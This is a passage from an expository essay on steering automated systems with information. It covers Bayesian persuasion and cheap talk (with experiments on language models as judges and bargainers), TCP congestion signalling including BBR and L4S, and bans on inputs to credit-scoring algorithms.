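where the sum runs over all messages. Beliefs after the message must average out to the belief before it. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The sender can't make the judge more suspicious on average, so every message that raises suspicion has to be balanced by one that lowers it. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that rational updating imposes no other restriction. For any set of beliefs with the right average, some rule produces them.

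The other constraint concerns what the receiver will do. If two messages lead to the same action, the sender can merge them without changing anything, so it is enough to consider messages that each recommend an action. Let v(a, ω) be the receiver's payoff from action a in state ω. The receiver follows the recommendation a if, for every alternative b,

Σ p(ω) q(a|ω) [v(a, ω) − v(b, ω)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, give the condition in this form. It is the *obedience condition*: given what it has been told, the receiver does at least as well by its own aims if it complies. For the recommendation to convict, guilty defendants contribute 0.3 × 1 × 1 and innocent ones contribute 0.7 × 3/7 × (−1), for a total of exactly zero. The recommendation to acquit has a surplus of 0.4.

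Under these two constraints, no investigation can produce convictions in more than 60% of cases. The judge convicts only when the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. If the judge convicts in a share c of cases, those cases contribute at least 0.5c to the average belief, which has to be 0.3, so c can't exceed 0.6. A judge who required a 90% chance of guilt would convict at most 0.3/0.9, or a third, of defendants, and the prosecutor would gain very little over telling the truth.

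Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method uses a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. By mixing two messages, the prosecutor can reach any point on a straight line between two points of this graph. For beliefs below 0.5, the highest such line rises from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. Its height is twice the prior, so a prior of 0.3 gives an expected payoff of 0.6.

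This line also explains the odd shape of the best rule. The judge is certain of innocence when acquitting, because reporting a guilty defendant as innocent would give up a possible conviction. The evidence for a conviction is only just strong enough, because making it stronger would reduce the number of convictions.

### Commitment

If the prosecutor instead learned the truth privately and could then say anything, they would prefer to report every innocent defendant as guilty, not just three in seven. The judge would expect this and ignore the reports, and convictions would fall to zero. A prosecutor who falsely claimed to be running a perfect investigation might get everyone convicted for a while, until the judge noticed that the court was convicting far more than 30% of defendants.

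Lin and colleagues divide commitment into three parts. The sender chooses a rule before learning the state, tells the receiver truthfully what the rule is, and then follows it. The messages may be vague or often wrong about individual cases, as the reports of guilt are, but a false statement about the rule would violate the second part.

Economists call communication without commitment *cheap talk*, and the standard model of it comes from a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. As in the earlier delegation example, one side can see the right number, which is between 0 and 1, but here that side only gives advice and the receiver chooses the action. The receiver wants the right number, the adviser wants one that is higher by a fixed bias, and each loses the square of the distance between the number chosen and the one they want. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) works out how much the adviser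 can credibly convey. With a bias of 0.01, the adviser can convey which of seven ranges contains the number. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser can convey only whether the number is below or above 0.26, and the receiver responds with 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who sees 0.26 wants 0.38, which is equally far from both responses, so advisers who see a number on either side of 0.26 have no reason to lie about which range it is in. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the adviser can't credibly convey anything.

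An adviser who could commit to a reporting rule would reveal the exact number, however large the bias. The receiver's action is always its best estimate of the number, and those estimates average 0.5 under every rule. Vagueness therefore can't raise the average action and only makes the action less accurate. With a bias of 0.12, commitment cuts the adviser's average loss from about 0.050 to 0.014 and the receiver's from about 0.035 to zero. Commitment can therefore benefit both sides, although in the courtroom it benefits only the prosecutor.

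How much a sender should reveal depends on how the sender's wishes change with the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who can commission a study for a politician trying to find the best policy. If new facts shift the lobbyist's ideal policy more than half as far as they shift the politician's, the lobbyist should commission a study that reveals everything. If they shift it less than half as far, the lobbyist should commission no study. This result doesn't depend on how extreme the lobbyist's favourite policy is.

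Commitment is a strong assumption, but some institutions come close to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, which requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and to medical journals that require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. A school also commits itself by adopting a coarse grading policy. The sender may even withhold some results if the receiver knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the sender discloses, since a sceptical receiver can treat silence as bad news. Even when the sender cannot commit, the model gives an upper limit on what the sender can gain from any communication with a rational receiver.

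### An indifferent judge

The 60% figure depends on a judge who convicts when the evidence is exactly balanced. If the judge acquits instead, convictions drop to zero. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) studies receivers that may take any action close enough to the best one, including the action that is worst for the sender.

They repair the rule by having the sender recommend whatever is best for the receiver with some small probability, and otherwise follow the old rule. If the prosecutor gives the honest recommendation one time in ten, the chance of reporting an innocent defendant as guilty falls from about 43% to 39%. The judge then gets 57 reports of guilt per 100 defendants, 30 of them correct, so the chance of guilt after such a report is about 0.53. The expected payoff from convicting is now about 0.05 higher than from acquitting. A judge who might settle for an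 action up to 0.05 worse than the best will therefore still convict, and the prosecutor loses only three convictions per 100 defendants.

Chen and Lin prove that the repair lowers the sender's payoff by at most about γ/(p_min Δ), where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Here γ is the largest shortfall the receiver will tolerate, p_min is the probability of the rarest state, and Δ is the smallest gap between the receiver's best and second-best actions in any state. The same quantity limits how much a sender could gain from a receiver whose errors favor the sender. The bound is loose in the courtroom example, where it allows a loss of 0.17 for a tolerance of 0.05, but it shows that a sender needs a bigger margin when the receiver is careless, when an important state is rare, or when the receiver barely cares which action it takes.

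The proof requires every action to be the receiver's unique best choice in at least one state. Chen and Lin's counterexample, adapted here to a traffic problem, shows what can go wrong without this condition. Suppose a delivery company's routing program can send vans through the town centre or round the ring road, and half of all days are market days. On ordinary days the program gains 1 by using the centre, and on market days both routes are equally good for it. The town gains 1 only if the vans take the ring road on a market day. In the classic model, the town announces market days truthfully, the program takes the ring road when it is indifferent, and the town gains 1/2 on average. But the centre is never worse for the program, so the program can use it every day and leave the town with 0. No small change to the announcements helps, because no belief makes the ring road strictly better.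 A small toll on the centre on market days would help, but it would change the payoffs as well as the information.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, extend these results and relax the condition. The earlier results require an action to be uniquely best in some known state, but here it is enough that no other action, or random mixture of other actions, does at least as well in every state. The ring road does not meet this weaker condition either.

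### Receivers that learn from experience

Many automated subjects learn by trying actions, recording the results and repeating what worked, without calculating a probability of guilt or anything else. In Lin and Chen's model, such a receiver meets the same sender over T rounds. The sender makes no commitments, and the receiver doesn't know the sender's rule and need not know the prior. Before each round, the receiver's algorithm sets how it will respond to each possible message, and the sender can then choose its rule.

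Lin and Chen measure the quality of learning by *regret*, the amount the receiver could have gained by using the best fixed response to each message from the beginning. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Against any receiver using such an algorithm, a sender can get close to its payoff in the classic model by choosing a rule with a small safety margin and using it in every round. The receiver learns what the messages mean by acting on them, so the sender can use the rule consistently instead of promising to follow it.

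The sender's shortfall can take a long time to shrink. A receiver with average regret δ may make mistakes of size √δ in a fraction √δ of the rounds, so the shortfall can be as large as √δ. With standard learning algorithms, average regret after T rounds shrinks like 1/√T, so the shortfall can shrink as slowly as T^(−1/4). At that rate, halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

A sender that keeps changing its rule can sometimes do better than the classic model allows. Chen and Lin give an example in which the state is equally often Good or Bad, the receiver wants to guess it, and the sender wants the guess to be wrong. A rational receiver guesses wrong at most half the time. But the sender can exploit a receiver that guesses whichever state has accompanied the current message more often in the past and breaks ties at random. The sender has two messages. It uses the first for a Good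 state, then a Bad one, then a Good one, and so on, and sends the second while it waits for the state it needs. When the first message accompanies a Good state, the receiver's records for that message are tied, so it guesses wrong half the time. When the first message accompanies a Bad state, Good is one ahead, so the receiver always guesses wrong. The receiver is therefore wrong in three quarters of the rounds with the first message and half of those with the second. The sender uses each message about half the time, so the receiver is wrong in 5/8 of all rounds.

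That learner is crude, since it would have been right twice as often after the first message by always guessing "Good". But Lin and Chen prove that a sender can also exploit some no-regret algorithms that respond to total past payoffs. Their sender keeps the meanings of two messages fixed for half the rounds and then swaps them. For a long time after the swap, the learner's old records outweigh its recent ones, and it takes actions it would never take if it knew either rule.

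A stronger standard of learning prevents this. An algorithm has no *swap regret* if, across all the occasions when the receiver took a given action after a given message, no other action would have been noticeably better on average. Against such a receiver, the sender can't do much better over the long run than in the classic model, even if the sender knows the algorithm and changes its own rule every round. The designer of an automated subject can therefore protect it from this manipulation by choosing such an algorithm. Lin and Chen point out that the protection can fail when the receiver has private information, as a bidder in an auction does.

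### Receivers with sources of their own

Suppose the judge also hears a witness whom the prosecutor doesn't control, and who is right 80% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. If the prosecutor keeps using the 3/7 rule, a report of guilt still raises the judge's probability of guilt to 0.5, but the witness's testimony then moves it to 0.8 or 0.2. The judge now convicts only when the witness also points to guilt, so convictions fall from 60% to 30%.

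| Prosecutor's rule | Convictions without the witness | Convictions with the witness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reveal nothing | 0% | 38% |
| Reveal everything | 30% | 30% |
| The 3/7 rule | 60% | 30% |
| Best rule given the witness | 17% | 43% |

A good signal can become worse than silence when its recipient also hears from a source the sender doesn't control. The 3/7 rule was the prosecutor's best option without a witness, but with the witness in court, the prosecutor would do better to say nothing. The new best rule leaves the judge's probability of guilt at either 0.8, where even a contrary witness doesn't prevent a conviction, or 0.2, where a supportive witness is just enough to produce one.

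To find the new rule, the prosecutor has to know how reliable the witness is. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) shows how a sender can learn the reliability of a receiver's private source without observing what the source says. In the paper's example, customers of an online marketplace also read an independent review site. The marketplace knows the quality of the product, what it told the customer, and whether the customer bought, but it never sees the review.

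With this method, the sender looks for the beliefs at which the receiver's behaviour suddenly changes. The sender compares the behaviour at two beliefs and, if it differs, tests a belief between them, repeating this until each change is located. In the courtroom, the prosecutor could try rules that bring the judge to different beliefs and record the verdicts separately for guilty and innocent defendants. As the belief passes 0.2, the conviction rate jumps from 0 to 80% for the guilty and from 0 to 20% for the innocent. As it passes 0.8, both rates jump to 100%. The positions of the jumps show how far the witness moves the judge, and their sizes show how often the witness says each thing about each kind of defendant. With more than two states, the number of combinations of beliefs and private messages can be huge, but Vurankaya and Topcu show that searching along a single line between two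 beliefs is enough. The sender then adopts one rule, with a margin for remaining errors, and keeps it.

The main result is that the sender's regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4). Regret is the total amount by which the sender falls short of one that knew the private source from the start. With sixteen times as many rounds, the bound on the total shortfall grows about eightfold, so the bound on the average shortfall per round halves. The sender eventually does almost as well as if it could hear the witness, but learning to do so takes many rounds of deliberately poor messages.

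The guarantee holds only if the receiver has just two actions and its private source stays the same throughout and is independent of the sender's message once the state is known. The sender must also know the prior, both sides' payoffs and the number of different signals the private source can produce. The time needed to compute the final rule can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The sender also publicly commits to a new rule each time it experiments, which is easier for a website than for an agency that has to consult the public before it changes a form.

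### Automated subjects

The obedience condition requires the sender to know what the receiver wants. This can be easier with a machine than with a person, because a routing program's objective may be written in its code. A sender that is unsure what the receiver wants has to account for the different possibilities. Suppose half of all judges convict only when the chance of guilt is at least 90%, and the prosecutor can't tell which kind of judge is hearing the case. The 3/7 rule then produces convictions in only 30% of cases. The best rule is the one designed for the strict judges, which produces convictions in 33%.

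Small differences in prior beliefs also matter. Under the 3/7 rule, a judge who starts from a 25% chance of guilt, not 30%, puts the chance at only 44% after a report of guilt, and acquits everyone. A judge who shares the prior but gives evidence too little weight also acquits everyone. In economist David Grether's model of biased updating, the odds of guilt after a message are the prior odds raised to a power α, multiplied by the strength of the evidence raised to a power β. A rational receiver has α = β = 1. If α is 1 but β is 0.8, the judge puts the chance of guilt at only 46% after a report of guilt. To get convictions, the prosecutor would have to reduce the share of innocent defendants reported as guilty to about 35%, and could then get convictions in 54% of cases.

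In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how language models update their beliefs in much the same situation. They had models act as the court in recorded trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with the evidence presented in three instalments. The most incriminating evidence came first in one version and last in the other. The larger models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with beliefs calculated using Bayes' rule. But convictions were more common when the incriminating evidence came first, even when the models were told to follow Bayes' rule. A rational court would show part of that gap too, because the two versions present different evidence until the last instalment. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all the models depart from Bayes' rule, under which the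 order should make no difference once all the evidence is in.

The models also differed. GPT-5 convicted in 22% of the cases it judged after the first and least incriminating instalment, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same instruction to follow Bayes' rule, convicted in 45%. A regulator that tuned its messages to one of these models could easily misjudge how the other would respond. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the same persuading model shifted the opinions of different receiving models by very different amounts.

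A sender can prepare for differences among receivers. Cheng and colleagues trained some small language models to persuade only Bayesian receivers and others to persuade a mixture of receivers with different biases. The models trained on the mixture changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more on average, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini, which was not used in training.

The assumption of a single source is hard to meet for a language-model agent that can search the web or query other programs, unless its operator restricts its actions. It is more realistic for a controller that reads one sensor or a program that gets all its data through one supplier.

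Commitment depends on which side is automated. A regulator can publish a simple program that generates its signals and let outsiders check that it runs as published, which satisfies all three parts of Lin and colleagues' definition. But *Truthful AI Advisors* points out that a language model usually gives advice after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind itself to a rule that outsiders can verify, so cheap talk describes it better.

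The receiver may be able to commit too. The judge in the original example gets 70 verdicts right with or without the prosecutor's reports, so the judge loses nothing by threatening to ignore them. If the judge could announce first that they will convict only if reports of guilt are right nine times out of ten, the prosecutor would have to run a much better investigation. Lin and colleagues argue that persuasion in long relationships therefore becomes bargaining over the rule. They also argue that much of the sender's advantage in the classic model comes from making the first offer rather than from knowing more.

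They tested this with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, chosen because they mostly gave correct answers to problems with known solutions. The largest payoff available to either side was 0.67, and an equal split would have given each 0.33. In o3's persuasion games, the proposer took 0.66 on average when the same side always made the proposal, and 0.49 when the two sides took turns. The instructions told the models to be rational and self-interested, so the experiment shows that they can work out the bargaining solution but is weaker evidence of how they would behave in ordinary use. The owner of an automated subject can instead program it to ignore any signal below a chosen standard of accuracy and tell the regulator, so the subject doesn't need to work anything out.

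## Slowing automated senders with congestion signals

Some automated subjects respond to a signal by a fixed rule that a programmer chose, without bargaining or weighing evidence. The internet depends on such subjects. Computers send data across it in packets, usually of up to about 1,500 bytes, and routers pass each packet from one link to the next. When packets reach a link faster than it can carry them, the router queues them, and it discards new arrivals when the queue is full. The sending computers belong to other people and run software that the router's owner didn't write, but most slow down when packets go missing.

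### The collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traces much of the cause of this and similar collapses to the senders' software.

The senders used the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), under which the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. If a timer runs out before the acknowledgement arrives, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. The usual rule for setting the timer worked only while the network was less than about 30% busy. At 75%, the time for a packet to go out and its acknowledgement to return could vary by a factor of sixteen, so timers often ran out while the packet was still waiting in a queue. The sender then sent a second copy, which lengthened the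 queue and made more timers run out. In a revised version of the paper, Jacobson and Karels (1988) wrote that routers were commonly dropping 10% of the packets they received.

Jacobson and Karels improved the senders' timer and made each sender treat a lost packet as evidence of congestion. Damage in transit destroyed far less than 1% of packets on most paths, so a missing packet usually meant a full queue. Routers already dropped packets when their queues were full, so they supplied this signal without modification.

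Jacobson tested the congestion rule with four pairs of machines sharing one slow link. Without the rule, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, and useful data filled only 75% of the link. With it, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and useful data filled nearly all of the link. The rule also narrowed the gap between connections. Without it, the slowest got 0.5 kilobytes per second and the fastest got 8, while with it, two got 8 and two got 4.5. The remaining gap arose because two receivers ran older software that saved up its acknowledgements, which made their senders transmit in bursts and lose packets about three times as often.

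### From the queue to the sender and back

Each sender keeps a *congestion window*, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. It releases a new packet only when an acknowledgement shows that an old one has left the network, so it sends about one window of packets per round trip.

Suppose a path holds 20 packets in transit, and the queue at its slowest link holds 20 more. A sender with a window of 40 packets fills both. When it raises the window to 41, one packet arrives at a full queue and the router drops it. The receiver's acknowledgements then show a gap or stop coming, so the sender treats the packet as lost, resends it, and halves its window to about 20, which is enough to keep the link busy while the queue empties. The sender then adds one packet to its window each round trip, and the queue overflows again about 20 round trips later.

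Engineers call this rule *additive increase, multiplicative decrease*. The sender has to keep trying higher rates because the router drops packets when demand is too high but sends no signal when it is too low. If two connections share a link equally and one ends, half the link stays idle until the other speeds up. Jacobson made the increase small because a network is easy to overload and slow to recover. He made the decrease proportional because queues in a congested network grow exponentially, and senders have to cut back at least as fast.

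The combination also tends to equalise shares, even though the senders have no information about each other. For example, two senders might have windows of 30 and 10 packets on a path that holds 40. When both lose a packet, they halve their windows to 15 and 5. The windows then grow at the same rate until they reach 25 and 15, when the path is full again. The gap has shrunk from 20 packets to 10, and the next round reduces it to 5.

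### Signalling before the queue is full

If a router drops packets only when its queue is full, the queue stays long and every packet has to wait in it. Jacobson therefore proposed that routers signal congestion as early as they could without leaving the link short of traffic. In 1993 he and Sally Floyd published a way of doing this, *random early detection*. The router keeps a running average of the queue's length. It might drop nothing while the average is below 5 packets, then drop arriving packets at random with a probability that rises to 2% as the average approaches 15. A sender with twice as many packets passing through the queue has about twice as many dropped. Random drops also keep the senders from all slowing down at once and leaving the link idle.

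Newer methods control waiting time instead of queue length. One of them, CoDel, tracks the shortest wait within a recent period to distinguish a standing queue from a burst that soon clears. It starts to drop packets when that wait exceeds a target, commonly 5 milliseconds.

*Explicit congestion notification*, or ECN, which became an internet standard in 2001, lets a router mark a packet instead of dropping it. The sender labels its packets to show that it supports ECN. A congested router changes the label to "congestion experienced", and the receiver repeats the warning in its acknowledgements until the sender confirms that it has reduced its window. This original form of ECN can report at most one congestion event to the sender per round trip.

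Dropping a packet both limits traffic and signals congestion, because the data fails to arrive whether or not the sender responds. Marking the packet instead only signals congestion, so the data does not have to be sent again, but a sender that ignores the mark loses nothing directly.

### The throughput formula

*The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm* (Mathis, Semke and colleagues, 1997) calculates how fast a sender will go if it follows Jacobson's rule. The calculation assumes that congestion signals arrive at regular intervals, with an average of p signals per packet, so the window climbs from W/2 to W and then halves.

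The climb takes W/2 round trips, and the average window is 3W/4, so the sender transmits 3W²/8 packets per cycle. Each cycle contains one signal, so it also contains 1/p packets. Setting the two equal gives W = √(8/(3p)). The sender transmits 3W/4 packets per round trip on average, and therefore

throughput ≈ (segment size / round-trip time) × 1.22/√p,

where the segment size is the amount of data in one packet and 1.22 is √(3/2).

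With segments of 1,460 bytes and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the first factor is 116,800 bits per second. If p is 0.0001, the second factor is 122, and the throughput is about 14 Mbit/s. If p is 0.0004, the throughput halves to about 7 Mbit/s. Because throughput is inversely proportional to the square root of p, a router has to signal four times as often per packet to fit twice as many senders onto a link.

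The constant depends on details of the software, and is 0.87 if the receiver acknowledges only every second packet. In simulations by Mathis and colleagues, the formula fitted reasonably well while p was below about 0.01. At higher loss rates, senders spent more time waiting for timers to run out and sent data more slowly than the formula predicts. The formula also fails for connections that end within a few cycles and for senders that have little to send. Several losses within one round trip may count as a single signal, so p can be lower than the share of packets lost.

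Senders with the same p can still run at different speeds. A sender 50 milliseconds away sends twice as fast as one 100 milliseconds away, because it completes twice as many round trips per second and regains its speed sooner.

### What the router leaves open

The router's signals affect how fast a sender transmits, but don't determine what it sends or to whom. When a connection slows down, a video service may switch to a blurrier picture, a backup may take longer, and a person may give up. The router's owner also doesn't decide how the sender's program works, and programmers have replaced Jacobson's rule several times without asking router owners.

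The signal contains very little information. If a router drops one packet in 10,000 at random, the entropy of its choices is about 0.0015 bits per packet. The sender in the example transmits about 1,200 packets per second, so the router regulates a stream of 14 million bits per second with fewer than 2 bits per second. This is enough because the sender mostly regulates its own pace. Packets leave the slowest link at that link's speed, their acknowledgements return with the same spacing, and the sender releases new packets at that pace, so the router only has to correct the number of packets in transit.

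### Connections that take more than their share

Senders on a shared queue don't necessarily meet the obedience condition. A program that keeps sending at full speed while other senders slow down can take capacity from them, so the system depends on most programmers choosing rules that make their programs slow down. A router with a single queue drops packets from every sender that uses it, although Jacobson expected routers to protect themselves from an aggressive computer by dropping most of its packets.

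Sarpkaya, Fund and Panwar (2024), in *To Adopt or Not to Adopt L4S-Compatible Congestion Control?*, paired TCP Prague, which responds to marks, with CUBIC on a 100 Mbit/s link. CUBIC is the most widely used rule today and, like Jacobson's, slows down when packets go missing. When the two shared a simple queue that marked packets, and CUBIC had marking switched off, Prague's throughput collapsed because it slowed down at the first marks while CUBIC carried on until the queue overflowed. With marking switched on in both, CUBIC lost throughput instead, because it cuts its window sharply after a mark while Prague trims its own slightly. In both cases, the sender that slowed down more got less throughput. Such simple marking queues are rare on the internet, if they exist at all, but Prague also took most of the link from CUBIC in a marking queue run by CoDel.

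Senders that slow down early face a similar penalty. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* traces the use of rising delay as a congestion warning back to TCP Vegas, a 1994 design that slowed down before any packets were lost. *TCP ROCCET* (2025) describes a sender that also monitors delay. When the queue could hold more than one *bandwidth-delay product*, the amount of data that fills the path, ROCCET got less than an equal share against both CUBIC and Google's newer BBRv3.

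A user can also take a larger share by opening several connections, which breaks no rule because the rule regulates connections rather than people. If a link gives each connection the same speed, someone who downloads a file over nine connections gets nine times the speed of a neighbour with one. The user's total speed also recovers faster after a single lost packet, because the loss halves only one of the nine windows.

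### BBR

BBR, a congestion control algorithm that Google introduced in 2016, estimates how fast the network is delivering its packets and how long a round trip takes when the queues are empty, then sends at the estimated delivery rate. For one round trip in every eight, it sends 25% faster to check whether more data gets through. The first version didn't slow down when packets were lost. If its extra packets overflowed the queue, competing senders that responded to loss would slow down, and BBR would measure a higher delivery rate and adopt it.

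*Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) showed that one BBR connection could hold 35–40% of a link shared with sixteen CUBIC connections. An equal share would have been about 6%, and BBR got roughly ten times as much as the average CUBIC connection.

BBR has a safety limit that keeps it from taking the whole link: it never has more data in transit than twice the product of its estimated rate and its estimated round-trip time. Suppose a long queue takes time T to empty and causes nearly all of the delay, and let s be BBR's share of a link with capacity c. About every ten seconds, BBR almost stops sending so that its own packets drain from the queue and it can measure the round-trip time of the empty path. But its competitors' packets are still in the queue, so it measures (1 − s)T. Its limit is then 2 × sc × (1 − s)T. The data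 it has in transit is scT, which reaches the limit when s is ½. The time BBR loses in the pauses lowers its average share further.

This calculation doesn't include the number of competitors, so BBR's share is about the same against one CUBIC connection as against sixteen. The limit's factor of two is set in the sender's program, and when Ware and colleagues changed it to four, BBR's share rose to about 75%, as the model predicts.

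Google later made BBR respond to loss. In *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) compared the three versions of BBR against a single competitor on links of 10 and 50 Mbit/s. Reno is a close descendant of Jacobson's rule.

| Version | Short queues | Long queues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BBRv1 (2016) | more than a fair share | less than a fair share |
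| BBRv2 (2019) | less than a fair share | less than a fair share, especially against CUBIC |
| BBRv3 (2023) | close to a fair share | less than a fair share against CUBIC, more against Reno than against CUBIC |

These results don't settle whether BBRv3 is fair in general. An earlier experiment with round trips of 100 milliseconds, instead of the 30 to 40 used here, found that BBRv3 took most of the link's bandwidth from CUBIC when queues were short. Sarpkaya and colleagues suggest that CUBIC recovers too slowly from a loss on such long paths. Queue length and path length therefore both affect how the bandwidth is divided, and a sender can't observe either directly. The outcome affects a lot of traffic, since a 2019 census attributed about 40% of the internet's traffic volume to BBR.

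### A queue for each connection

A router can keep a separate queue for each connection and serve the queues in turn, so that it does not have to rely on senders to slow down. A sender that ignores the congestion signals then mainly lengthens its own queue. This combines the signal with a limit on outputs, because the router itself divides the link's capacity among the connections.

Sarpkaya, Fund and Panwar measured how well this protects Prague. The table gives Prague's speed, then its competitor's, in Mbit/s, when the queue can hold one bandwidth-delay product. FQ-CoDel is a common form of per-connection queueing, and the dual queue is part of a newer system called L4S. With its optional "fallback" on, Prague behaves more like an older sender when it detects an older type of queue.

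| Competitor | FQ-CoDel | Dual queue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CUBIC, marking off | 47.3 and 48.0 | 42.0 and 53.0 |
| BBRv2, marking off | 47.6 and 47.6 | 26.2 and 68.2 |
| CUBIC, with Prague's fallback on | 47.4 and 48.1 | 8.6 and 86.8 |

FQ-CoDel produced almost equal shares in every case, whatever rule the competitor followed. But it gives each connection a turn, so someone who opens nine connections gets nine turns. The router also has to tell connections apart, which is harder when a virtual private network wraps many of them into one. It needs to manage the length of the separate queues too. In a version without this management, BBRv1 still harmed Prague when the queues were short.

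### L4S

L4S ("low latency, low loss, scalable throughput") is a set of specifications published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. It addresses a weakness shown by the throughput formula. To go ten times as fast, a sender following Jacobson's rule needs signals to be a hundred times rarer per packet, and so ten times rarer per second. Livingood (2026), in *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment Observations*, calculates that at 10 Gbit/s and a 50-millisecond round trip, such a sender would receive one signal every 47.5 minutes. Most connections would end before receiving any. A sender using CUBIC would receive one every 3.5 seconds.

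An L4S sender's speed is proportional to 1/p instead of 1/√p, where p is the fraction of packets that carry a congestion signal. Signals therefore arrive equally often at any speed, every 12.5 milliseconds in Livingood's example. The receiver reports how many packets were marked, and the sender reduces its window in proportion. Routers can signal this often because they mark packets instead of dropping them. These small, frequent corrections let the sender keep the link full with hardly any queue.

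Older senders would lose too much speed if they received marks this early, so an L4S router puts packets labelled for L4S in one queue and all others in a second. It might start marking in the L4S queue when the wait reaches 1 millisecond, and start signalling in the other when the wait reaches 5 milliseconds. The router also makes the marking rate in the L4S queue proportional to the square root of the signalling rate in the other. An older sender's speed depends on that square root, so both kinds of sender should slow down by about the same amount.

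As the table shows, this works fairly well against CUBIC but less well against BBRv2, because the link between the queues is designed for a particular response to loss. Prague's fallback made the results much worse. It apparently misidentified the dual queue as an older kind and slowed down far more than necessary. Prague got a slightly smaller share against CUBIC, but its packets waited less than half a millisecond in the dual queue.

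Livingood describes an L4S label as the application's promise to slow down quickly when it receives congestion marks. He argues that applications have little reason to abuse the label because it brings no extra capacity. But an application could still use the label to get into the short queue and then ignore the marks.

### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

Comcast became the first internet provider to offer this kind of service to its cable customers in early 2025, according to *A DualPI2 Module for Mahimahi* (2026), and T-Mobile has begun deploying L4S on its US 5G network. Livingood, who works for Comcast, reports that the service had reached more than ten million homes by January 2026. Spectrum launched it in four US metropolitan areas in May and plans to extend it nationwide (Spectrum, 2026). Apple's FaceTime and NVIDIA's game-streaming service already support L4S.

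On Comcast's network, the 99th-percentile delay on a busy downstream connection used to be about 65 milliseconds. Better management of the ordinary queue cut it to about 33, and the new low-latency queue cut it to about 18, close to the 13 to 17 milliseconds of an idle connection. About two-thirds of the improvement came from managing the old queue, which required no change to the senders. *L4S with Apple devices* (Cheshire, 2025) likewise reported that L4S roughly halved delay under load on Comcast's already well-managed service.

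The gains from L4S vary with the application and the network. *Extending Low Latency Service Across the Internet* (Singh, Sarpkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study of Apple services on Comcast, in which L4S reduced the worst delays for interactive traffic and large downloads but did little for short bursts of iCloud synchronisation. *Fake It No More* (Alioua, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when video was sent over an emulated mobile network, L4S reduced the 95th-percentile queueing delay by 35% but the sender's throughput fell by 42%. The shorter delay may be worth the lost throughput for a video call, but not for a film that can load in advance.

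How well L4S works also depends on where congestion occurs. Singh and colleagues placed an L4S router on the receiver's home connection and created congestion elsewhere on the path, at routers with ordinary queues. With only the home connection congested, an L4S sender averaged 54 Mbit/s against one CUBIC competitor. Its speed fell to 27.9 Mbit/s when the congestion was inside a network along the way, to 18.2 when it was at the link between two networks, and to 10.4 when it was on the sender's own connection. Average queueing delay rose by more than 13 milliseconds in all three cases, because packets were waiting in a queue that the L4S router didn't control.

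Replacing every router along such paths would require many companies to cooperate. Singh and colleagues instead propose that networks advertise which routers support L4S and steer labelled packets onto routes that use them. Where several kinds of traffic share a link, an ordinary router would serve labelled packets first, up to a fixed rate, so that they couldn't crowd out other traffic. On a national test network, this approach largely restored the performance of L4S applications with an acceptable effect on other traffic.

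## Withholding inputs from credit and pricing algorithms

Lawmakers more often forbid a program to use certain inputs than add new ones, such as a congestion signal. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), for example, prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age, marital status and certain other characteristics. Lenders commonly respond by removing these characteristics from the data their scoring programs receive.

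A legislator can ban an input without understanding the program, and an inspector can check compliance by reading a list of inputs. The ban also suits software better than people, since a loan officer who has met an applicant can't easily prove that the applicant's race made no difference. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Gillis describes a man whose credit limit was twenty times his wife's. The lender, Goldman Sachs, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender".

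### How a permitted input replaces a forbidden one

A *proxy* is a permitted input that carries much of the information in a forbidden one. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B. It may not use group membership, but it may use records of where applicants buy groceries, and 90% of group A but only 10% of group B use a certain shop. A program that approves only the shop's customers will approve 90% of group A and 10% of group B. A program that used group membership to approve only group A would approve 100% of group A and none of group B. The ban changes the decision for one applicant in ten, because shop use carries 0.53 of the 1 bit of information in group membership.

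Removing the shop from the data may not help much, because several weak proxies together can replace a strong one. If eleven other variables each predict an applicant's group correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is correct 92% of the time.

A program that predicts defaults will use variables in this way only if doing so improves its predictions. Race might improve them because it is correlated with wealth, which the lender can't observe. Better data on wealth would then reduce the program's reliance on race. But age may be relevant in its own right, because an older borrower is less likely to live long enough to repay a long loan. Gillis points out that when a forbidden characteristic is itself relevant, more data just helps the program reconstruct it more accurately.

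### Gillis's simulated lender

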